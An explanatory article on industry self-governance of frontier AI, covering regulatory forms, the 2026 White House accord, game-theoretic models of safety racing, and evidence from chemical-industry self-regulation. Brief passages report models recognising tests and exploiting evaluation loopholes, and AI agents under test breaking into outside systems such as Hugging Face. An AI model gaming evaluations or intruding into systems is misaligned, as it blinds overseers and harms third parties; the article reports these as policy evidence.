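# Industry self-governance of AI and the funding of research on it

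## What industry self-governance of AI is

Industry self-governance of AI means that companies that build AI systems set and apply rules for their own conduct. They can do this alone or together. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rules deal mainly with safety. They cover what a company tests a model for, how it protects the model from intruders, when it holds back a release and whom it tells when something goes wrong.

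Industry self-governance is far older than AI. Guilds of merchants and craftsmen enforced quality standards to protect the reputation of their goods, and private bodies in the United States today write rules for stockbrokers, nuclear power stations and oil producers. Those industries also answer to public regulators, while the private rules in frontier AI have much less legal backing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties.

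### Self-governance, self-regulation and co-regulation

Self-governance is the broadest of the three terms and covers any rule that companies set and apply to their own conduct. Self-regulation is its collective form, in which an industry sets common rules for its members. For example, four rival companies that each adopt their own testing policy are governing themselves separately, and they begin to regulate themselves as an industry when they agree on one policy and hold each other to it.

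Journalists and politicians use the term more loosely. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities ("the accord"), which six companies made with the White House in September 2026, is a borderline case. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal industry self-regulation, and the six companies did sign a common text. But each signatory runs its own controls, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

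Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules and a public authority approves them, supervises their use or can enforce them. Unlike in self-regulation, somebody outside the industry can refuse what the industry proposes. An agency may have to approve private rules before they take effect, or a legislature may order an industry to regulate itself and leave the content of the rules to the companies. In other cases, officials and companies draft and enforce the rules together.

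### From private policy to law

One possible rule is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. These might include helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. The rule's force can change a great deal even if its wording stays the same, as the table shows.

| Form of the rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
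|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The company | The company's own staff | Whatever management decides; outsiders may never hear of it |
| Published promise | The company | Its staff, and outsiders as far as the company discloses its results | Criticism and lost trust; possibly legal claims for misleading customers or investors |
| Joint promise to a government | Companies and officials, by negotiation | Each company, sometimes with an auditor of its choosing | Political displeasure and a stronger case for legislation |
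| Joint body with membership rules | The members, through the body | The body's staff, or auditors it accredits | Penalties that members accepted on joining, up to expulsion |
| Body under a public agency | The body, with the agency's approval | The body, while the agency inspects the body | Fines or exclusion from the trade; the agency can step in |
| Binding law | A legislature or regulator | A regulator and the courts | Legal penalties, court orders or lawsuits |

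A private policy can be strict, but the people who want the model released can usually overrule the people who test it, and can rewrite the policy just before launch. Basu recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of that dispute only through leaked emails.

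When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can compare its conduct with them. The rules usually appear in a safety framework, in which the company sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law requires the company to make. The company still chooses the tests and decides which results count as dangerous, and outsiders often have only the company's own summary.

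When several companies make the same promise to a government, each can see that its rivals have accepted the same burden, and officials have a stake in the outcome. The first large example in AI, the commitments companies gave the White House in 2023, came close to the rule above. The companies pledged internal and external testing before release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that the pledges were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available. The 2026 accord is more specific about who checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord is no stronger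 on breaches than the 2023 commitments. President Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) observes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

A joint body allows someone other than the company to rule that a breach took place. The members write the testing standard together, the body or its auditors review the evidence, and a company that skipped the test faces a penalty it agreed to when it joined. The penalty's effect depends on how valuable membership is, because a company can simply leave if customers, insurers and investors do not care whether it belongs.

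When a public agency supervises a self-regulatory organisation, members cannot avoid its rules by leaving. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually dependent on industry money, that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion ends their business. An AI body like this could bar a company from releasing an untested model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they took FINRA as the model after first seeking federal oversight. The current plan includes no government oversight,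 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would therefore be one row above FINRA in the table.

Law differs from all of these because a company cannot opt out of it. Its content may still come from industry. American regulators, for example, have copied many of the oil industry's private standards into public rules. Courts can also sometimes act without a testing rule. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California statute on computer access after its agents got into another company's systems. Such a suit comes after the harm that a testing rule aims to prevent.

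Some arrangements fit no single row. In August 2026 the White House settled on a framework for vetting frontier models before release. The government does the vetting, as a regulator would, but companies choose whether to take part. The public cannot read the terms, because the White House planned to share them only with a select group of companies, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the president to release the framework. A company's published promise is better than the government's framework in this one respect, because outsiders can read it.

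The table ranks rules by how hard they are to escape, not by how much safety they produce. A company that enforces a demanding private policy may stop a release that a vaguely worded statute would allow. Rules in the lower rows are more likely to stay in force after a change of management or a bad financial quarter.

### Four jobs any scheme must do

A scheme anywhere on the scale has to set rules, check compliance, impose consequences and revise the rules. Each of these jobs is harder than the testing rule suggests.

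Setting the rule includes deciding what its terms cover. "Every new model" might or might not include an updated version of an old one. "Release" might mean only sale to the public, or it might also include first use by a company's own engineers, which matters if the danger is that a model breaks out of its test environment. The accord's signatories chose the broader definition and agreed to monitor models during training as well as deployment.

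Checking is technically difficult, in addition to requiring access. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A company could therefore run every test in good faith and still get the wrong answer, and an auditor who confirms only that the tests were run learns little about the model's dangerous capabilities.

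A consequence has to outweigh what the company gained from the breach, and the breach itself has to trigger it. Duball writes that the companies and the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters that the government would catch those who misuse frontier models, and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with them. But these agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats, and a company that releases an untested model without causing harm may not have committed a crime.

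Frameworks need revision because their tests become outdated as models improve, and public bodies face the same problem. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological advance had helped make the principles in an earlier report by the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence "obsolete", though the report was less than two years old. A company can revise its own framework quickly but can also weaken it just as quickly, so a scheme also needs a rule about who may change the rules and with what notice.

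### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- July 2023: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices.
- September 2023: Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere, join the White House commitments.
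- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
- May 2024: Around the summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish how they will measure the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* records.
- September 2025: California enacts the first state law on frontier AI.
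- June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on which the confidential vetting framework rests.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the intrusion sets off a new push for safety measures.
- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls for a US organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, with most of its money coming from industry.
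- August 2026: The White House goes over its voluntary vetting framework with the leading companies.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of several rival companies support him.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) relates.
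- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the accord at the White House.
- December 2026: Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and the period in which SAFA's founders hoped to launch it, the end of 2026 or early 2027, has begun.

### The policy question

Governments have to decide how far to rely on such schemes, and whether to use them alongside law or instead of it. In September 2026, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, partly because the models are so complex that outsiders find it "very hard" to get into them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal, who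 directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objects on different grounds. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who writes them, and he has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. On this view, a joint scheme could work as its founders intend and still do harm by shutting out smaller competitors.

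Some signatories treat the accord as provisional. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start, and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. There is a case for starting with voluntary rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Voluntary rules could apply in the meantime and show which tests are worth requiring. The White House appears to have wanted something similar. It told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government stepped in further, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

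The same sequence can also delay legislation indefinitely, since a legislature that sees an industry policing itself has less reason to act. Much of the disagreement is about which effect is stronger and whether companies would keep a costly promise in the meantime.

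## Why competing companies would restrain themselves, and when they would not

Whether a company keeps a costly safety promise depends largely on what it stands to gain. It can gain from keeping the promise even when no law requires it to, because customers avoid products they distrust and an accident can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies have these incentives too, but that the incentives appear weaker than in other industries. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

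Competition does not always reduce investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several rivals build products on it. Rivalry generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Frontier developers are usually in the provider's position.

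### A shared risk in numbers

In a collective-action problem, every member of a group would gain if all made an effort, but each does better by leaving the effort to the others. A small model shows how AI safety can take this form.

Suppose a safety measure costs a firm c dollars a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by d. An accident costs each of the industry's n firms L dollars, whichever firm caused it, and costs people outside the industry H dollars in total. Before subtracting c, the measure saves the firm that pays for it an average of dL dollars a year. It saves the industry as a whole ndL, and society, including the industry, d(nL + H).

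An accident at one firm can hurt its rivals. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, attributes this to shared reputation. Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they blame the whole industry, and new regulation then applies to every firm. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, for instance, the shares of other chemical companies also fell.

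Suppose an accident would cost each of five firms $10 billion and everyone else a combined $200 billion, and a measure would cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. These numbers are invented for illustration. The measure is worth $100 million a year to the firm that adopts it, $500 million to the five firms together and $2.5 billion to society. Whether anyone adopts it depends on which of three ranges its cost falls into.

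| Yearly cost of the measure | Who gains more than the cost | What gets it adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | The firm that adopts it | The firm's own interest |
| $100 million to $500 million | The industry, but not the firm alone | Rules that the firms enforce on one another |
| $500 million to $2.5 billion | Society, but not the industry | Law, liability or other outside pressure |

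A measure that costs each firm $300 million falls in the middle band. If all five firms adopt it, each gains $500 million from the five reductions in risk and comes out $200 million ahead. A firm that drops the measure while the other four keep it loses $100 million of protection but saves $300 million, so it comes out $400 million ahead instead of $200 million. Such a firm is a free rider, because it benefits from the others' restraint without sharing the cost. All five firms have the same incentive to drop the measure, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

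Liability can remove the need for an industry rule. If courts made the firm that caused an accident pay a tenth of the outsiders' losses ($20 billion), the $300 million measure would just pay for itself, and the firm would have reason to adopt it without a rule.

Frontier AI departs from this model in several ways, only some of which make restraint less likely. Having few firms helps, because each firm in an industry of five captures a fifth of what its measure is worth to the industry, compared with a hundredth in an industry of a hundred. A few firms can also watch each other closely, although a single holdout then leaves a large part of the risk in place.

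A bigger problem is that nobody knows d. Two companies can put the same measure in different bands, and a company that thinks the danger is remote will resist a rule that its rivals consider well worthwhile. A company's loss, L, is also limited, because a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, while H has no limit. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst accidents. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more measures fall into the band where companies act only under outside pressure. If the harm is irreversible, a yearly average is also a poor guide, because any number of good years can't make up for the bad one.

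### How large a penalty has to be

An industry that wants its firms to adopt the $300 million measure has to make skipping it expensive. A firm that cares only about money complies if the measure's cost, c, is at most dL + pF, where dL is the value of the measure's protection to the firm itself, p is the chance that an industry body detects a firm that skips the measure, and F is the penalty. Since dL is $100 million, the expected penalty, pF, has to supply the other $200 million. F must therefore be at least $800 million if the body catches one offender in four, $400 million if it catches half, and $4 billion if it catches one in twenty.

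Few private bodies could collect sums like these. A club can impose only the punishments its members accept, and the law limits even those. As Lenox notes, American antitrust law bars firms from organising a boycott of a rival or raising the rival's costs, and fines are likely to worry the competition authorities. Expulsion is therefore often the only serious sanction left.

Expulsion takes away only the benefits a firm gets from membership. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs that give only their members a good name but produce a cleaner environment for everybody. An expelled member therefore loses only the good name. In the example, an expelled AI company would still benefit from the lower risk that the other four pay for, and would also save $300 million a year. The threat of expulsion would deter it only if membership were worth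 at least $800 million.

The other members may also hesitate to carry out a threat to expel a firm. If a body with five members expels one, it can no longer claim to speak for the industry, and it can no longer hold that firm to any other rules the firm was still following. Expulsion from FINRA is a stronger threat, because most stockbrokers need membership to work.

Weak penalties also affect who joins. Lenox sorts firms by whether they take part in a programme and whether they actually restrain themselves. Leaders do both, and free riders do neither. Laggards join for the reputation and legal protection but do little to restrain themselves. Loners restrain themselves but don't join, in some cases because membership would associate them with the laggards. If nobody checks members or expels any of them, a programme tends to attract the companies with the most to hide.

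Such a programme can still survive. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on chemical companies to compare two explanations for why firms stay: to get a benefit that only members receive, or to preserve an institution that helps the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation. This makes sense for a company with an unusually large stake. In the example, a firm that would lose $40 billion in an accident gains $400 million from the $300 million measure, so it will adopt the measure whatever the others do.

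In the chemical industry, the free riders tended to be small producers or companies with little chemical business, and Lenox suspects that outsiders hardly minded that they stayed out. But in frontier AI, a company that stays out may have a model as powerful as those of the companies that join, and an accident at that company could be just as bad.

### The threat of regulation

Outside pressure can lead companies to restrain themselves before any law exists. Lenox calls the prospect of government regulation the most obvious reason for an industry to regulate itself, and companies will accept a private scheme as long as it costs them less than the law they would otherwise expect. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* likewise attributes discipline in effective programmes to the threat of regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations.

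The threat of regulation can be added to the same calculation. Suppose that a new law would cost each firm $2 billion a year, and that one firm's compliance makes the law ten percentage points less likely. That firm's expected gain is $200 million, which exactly covers the shortfall on the $300 million measure. But all five firms benefit if the law is avoided, so each would again prefer to leave compliance to the others. Having few firms helps here too, because a large developer knows that its own refusal to cooperate may be enough to bring about the law.

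In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) worked out how an industry body behaves under such a threat. In their model, an agent such as a broker invests a customer's money, and only the agent sees the return. After a good return, the agent can report a bad one and keep the difference. The customer can remove the incentive to lie by leaving the agent a generous share of good returns. Alternatively, somebody can investigate some of the bad reports and punish the agents who lied. The more investigations there are, the smaller the share customers need to offer.

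In the model, the industry body decides how often to investigate its members, the agents, and aims to do what is best for them. Frequent investigations would leave the agents with less money, so the body investigates less often than customers would choose, even if nobody in it is corrupt. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives otherwise competing agents substantial market power.

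A government that sides with the customers changes the outcome. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) assumes that the body first chooses how often to investigate and that the government observes this rate. The government can then add its own investigations, which cost more than the body's, and the customers pay for both. For illustration, if the government wants 30 of every 100 bad reports investigated and the body alone would investigate ten, the government would add the missing 20 at a higher cost. Since the checking will happen anyway, the body prefers to do all of it at the lower cost, so it raises its own rate to 30 and no further. The government then investigates nobody. The threat of government investigations is enough to increase enforcement, but only to the level the government would have insisted on.

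The result depends on the order of moves. Van Koten changed one assumption, so that the body announces a policy but the government learns only afterwards how rigorous the checks were. The body then has a reason to announce stricter checks than it carries out. The government expects this and does all the checking itself, which is wasteful because the body could have done the same work for less.

In a laboratory in Prague, van Koten ran the game with 216 people in pairs. One player acted as the industry body and the other as the government, and both chose at the same time. In the main version, fewer than half of the pairs reached the predicted outcome in the early rounds, but 75 to 85 per cent did in the last few of the ten rounds. As a remedy, van Koten proposes that a public authority check whether the body carries out its announced policy and penalise it if it does not.

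Frontier AI looks more like van Koten's version of the game than the original. Outsiders can read a company's test results, but they cannot easily tell how hard the company searched for bad ones. In the original model, the government's investigations cost more than the industry body's but are just as good. In frontier AI, a government that lacks the experts and the access may be unable to take over the checking, however much it spends. An industry body has to do less to keep the government from stepping in when the government could do little by itself.

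It also matters whether companies believe the threat of government action. The White House has made such a threat by demanding that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on standards, but Congress has yet to pass a statute on frontier AI. Fraud is a repeated and limited harm, so a government that finds a self-regulatory body too lax can tighten enforcement to protect the next customer, but after an irreversible AI accident there may be little it can correct.

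An industry body can also displace other kinds of discipline. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, studied agents whose customers can punish them through their reputations. They found that an industry body's investigations could leave the agents better off and the customers worse off by crowding out these penalties. An AI company certified by its peers might similarly face fewer hard questions from its customers.

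### Racing to be first

A company that skips a safety measure may save time as well as money, and the time may matter far more if the first company to reach some goal wins most of the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

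A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case they consider, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But the change also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ/(en) is above one, the teams choose full safety.

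The parameter μ sets how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 60 per cent and eliminates the two-team risk. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because corner-cutting then counts for less.

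More information makes this race more dangerous. When two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, the risk under the same formulas is 67 per cent instead of 50, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. The risk is also 67 per cent when both teams know each other's capabilities, but then the danger comes from a leader with a rival close behind. Extra teams usually add to the risk too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that gambled.

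The model suits a race that ends with the first powerful AI, where only the winner's precautions matter. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must look like this. Companies may instead keep competing to stay ahead, with no end point. Being first may not be a large advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, any of whom might punish a careless leader.

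Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relaxes the assumption that the winner takes everything. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, but the rival can still win. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to earn. This lets Gan separate two reasons companies move fast. Each company considers only the part of the added danger that falls on itself, as in the collective-action model, and each also wants to take the prize from the others.

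Gan models three companies in a pessimistic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interest, lowers this to 6 per cent. If the companies did not compete for the prize but still ignored the danger they posed to each other, the chance would be 12 per cent. If they took that danger fully into account but still competed for the prize, it would be 33 per cent. Competition for the prize therefore seems to add more risk than ignoring the danger to each other does, though Gan set the strength of the prize so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, and the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

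Gan finds that a rule that makes development safer also makes companies less afraid of speed. If every company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 per cent, but by less than it might have without that response. Gan therefore expects the September 2026 accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

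### Changing the incentives

Askell and colleagues argue that a race to the bottom on safety is possible but not inevitable. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have avoided one. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability, customers and self-regulation have made companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. The same forces could change the choice AI companies face. Cooperation here means that every company keeps spending an acceptable amount on safety, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

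In their account, a company is more likely to cooperate when:

- it trusts the others to do so
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates
- it loses little if it turns out to be the only one
- it gains little by exploiting the others' restraint
- it expects to suffer if nobody cooperates.

The $300 million measure shows how these factors work together. A firm gains $200 million if all adopt the measure and loses $200 million if it adopts alone. It gains $400 million if only the others adopt it, and nothing if nobody does. Whatever the others do, the firm is $200 million better off without the measure, so trust alone cannot help. Suppose, though, that customers can see who complies, and that a firm which cheats while the others comply loses $300 million of business. Cheating then yields only $100 million, so a firm that expects the others to comply will comply too. It would still lose $200 million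 if it complied alone. With these invented figures, complying is the better choice if the firm thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the others will all comply rather than all refuse.

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies. Companies and others can correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far rivals' interests conflict. They can do safety research together, and they can open more of AI development to outside scrutiny so that each company can see what the others do. They can also add penalties, and rewards such as early access to the newest computing hardware for companies that meet high standards.

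Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this idea to two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is high enough, slowing down is an equilibrium, and a race in which both always go at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

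In that middle range, whether a firm does better to race or hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do, so even a firm willing to restrain itself may be right to race. In one example, the leader faces a rival that will never slow down. Measured against its initial profits, the leader earns 0.3448 if it races throughout, and 0.3396 if it advances only as fast as safety knowledge until the rival catches up and then races again. So it races from the start. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, it does better to hold back.

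Both firms therefore need to see what the other is doing. When companies keep their strongest models internal for a long time, one that breaks the slowdown can build a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range the slowdown can then collapse. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react to what they see later. Companies that adjust their plans every few months are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is a reason to favour openness about internal models.

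The argument that companies will cooperate is weakest when the stakes are high. Askell and colleagues concede that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into a single round, leaving no chance to retaliate. Courts also can't do much about a company after a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is small will keep racing when a more worried rival would slow down. In most industries, experience eventually settles such disagreements, but in AI the accident that settled them might be irreversible.

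## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Older industries provide some evidence on how often companies restrain one another. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators each set up a private scheme after a disaster. Researchers have measured the chemical scheme more thoroughly than any other, and its results were mostly disappointing. The nuclear scheme has a much better reputation, but the evidence for its success is weaker.

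### What chemical companies promised

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people and hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation in the United States. The share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

Canadian chemical producers started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, describes large multinationals as the main force behind it. They could not distance themselves from accidents at their own plants, and they had concluded that advertising would not repair the industry's image unless smaller companies improved too.

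Every member of the association had to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, the handling of products and relations with neighbours. The codes specified which procedures companies had to have but set no targets for results. For example, a member had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but decided for itself how large the reduction would be. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

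Enforcement was weak too. King and Lenox quote a board member who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how each member was doing.

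The association later became stricter. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to comply and began to tell a committee of its board which companies were lagging. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had expelled nobody. Outside verification was still optional and confirmed only that a company had a management system, not that the system worked.

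### Pollution, and the problem of who joins

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their emissions, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then calculated how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

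Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that estimates the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore does not establish that the programme held members back, but it found no sign that the programme helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that non-members were also making.

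Because companies choose whether to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. Companies with dirty plants may join for protection against criticism, and members will then look bad even if the programme helps them. Others may join to get credit for a clean-up they already planned, which would make the programme look effective even if it does nothing.

Economists try to solve this self-selection problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes a company's chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrate one of theirs with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow must spend that money anyway, joining Responsible Care now costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nobody in Louisiana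 has put pressure on it. Any change at the Louisiana plant that is correlated with the pressure in New Jersey should then be due to the programme. The method fails if Dow transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other, because the pressure in New Jersey could then affect the Louisiana plant even without the programme.

Another of their instrumental variables is whether a company belonged to the trade association before 1989. These early members had joined for lobbying and other services, before the codes existed.

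The 2013 version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study covers 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee, and its main estimate was compatible with anything from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that any increase may have occurred because regulators watched members less closely, or because companies treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up. Their results apply to the programme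 before the association began to require outside certification in the early 2000s.

### Accidents and share prices

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants, owned by 1,867 firms, from 1988 to 2001. These plants had 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members tended to have larger and more polluting plants, so this comparison does not show the programme's effect.

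The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required it to control. A firm with a high share gave up little by promising to cut pollution, so it was more likely to join. Equipment that cleans exhaust gases does little to prevent explosions or falls, so the law should have affected accidents only by making membership more attractive.

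Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The size of that estimate may not be reliable. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. A second method, which compared members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or about 30 per cent given the members' actual rate of 1.59.

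The estimates also conflict with one another. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked separately at accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes. Their model implies that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. Both figures cannot be right, because the second should include every accident counted in the first. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme probably reduced accidents than to rely on the 69 per cent figure.

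The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, collected 92 accidents that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days, adjusting for wider market movements. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. The loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

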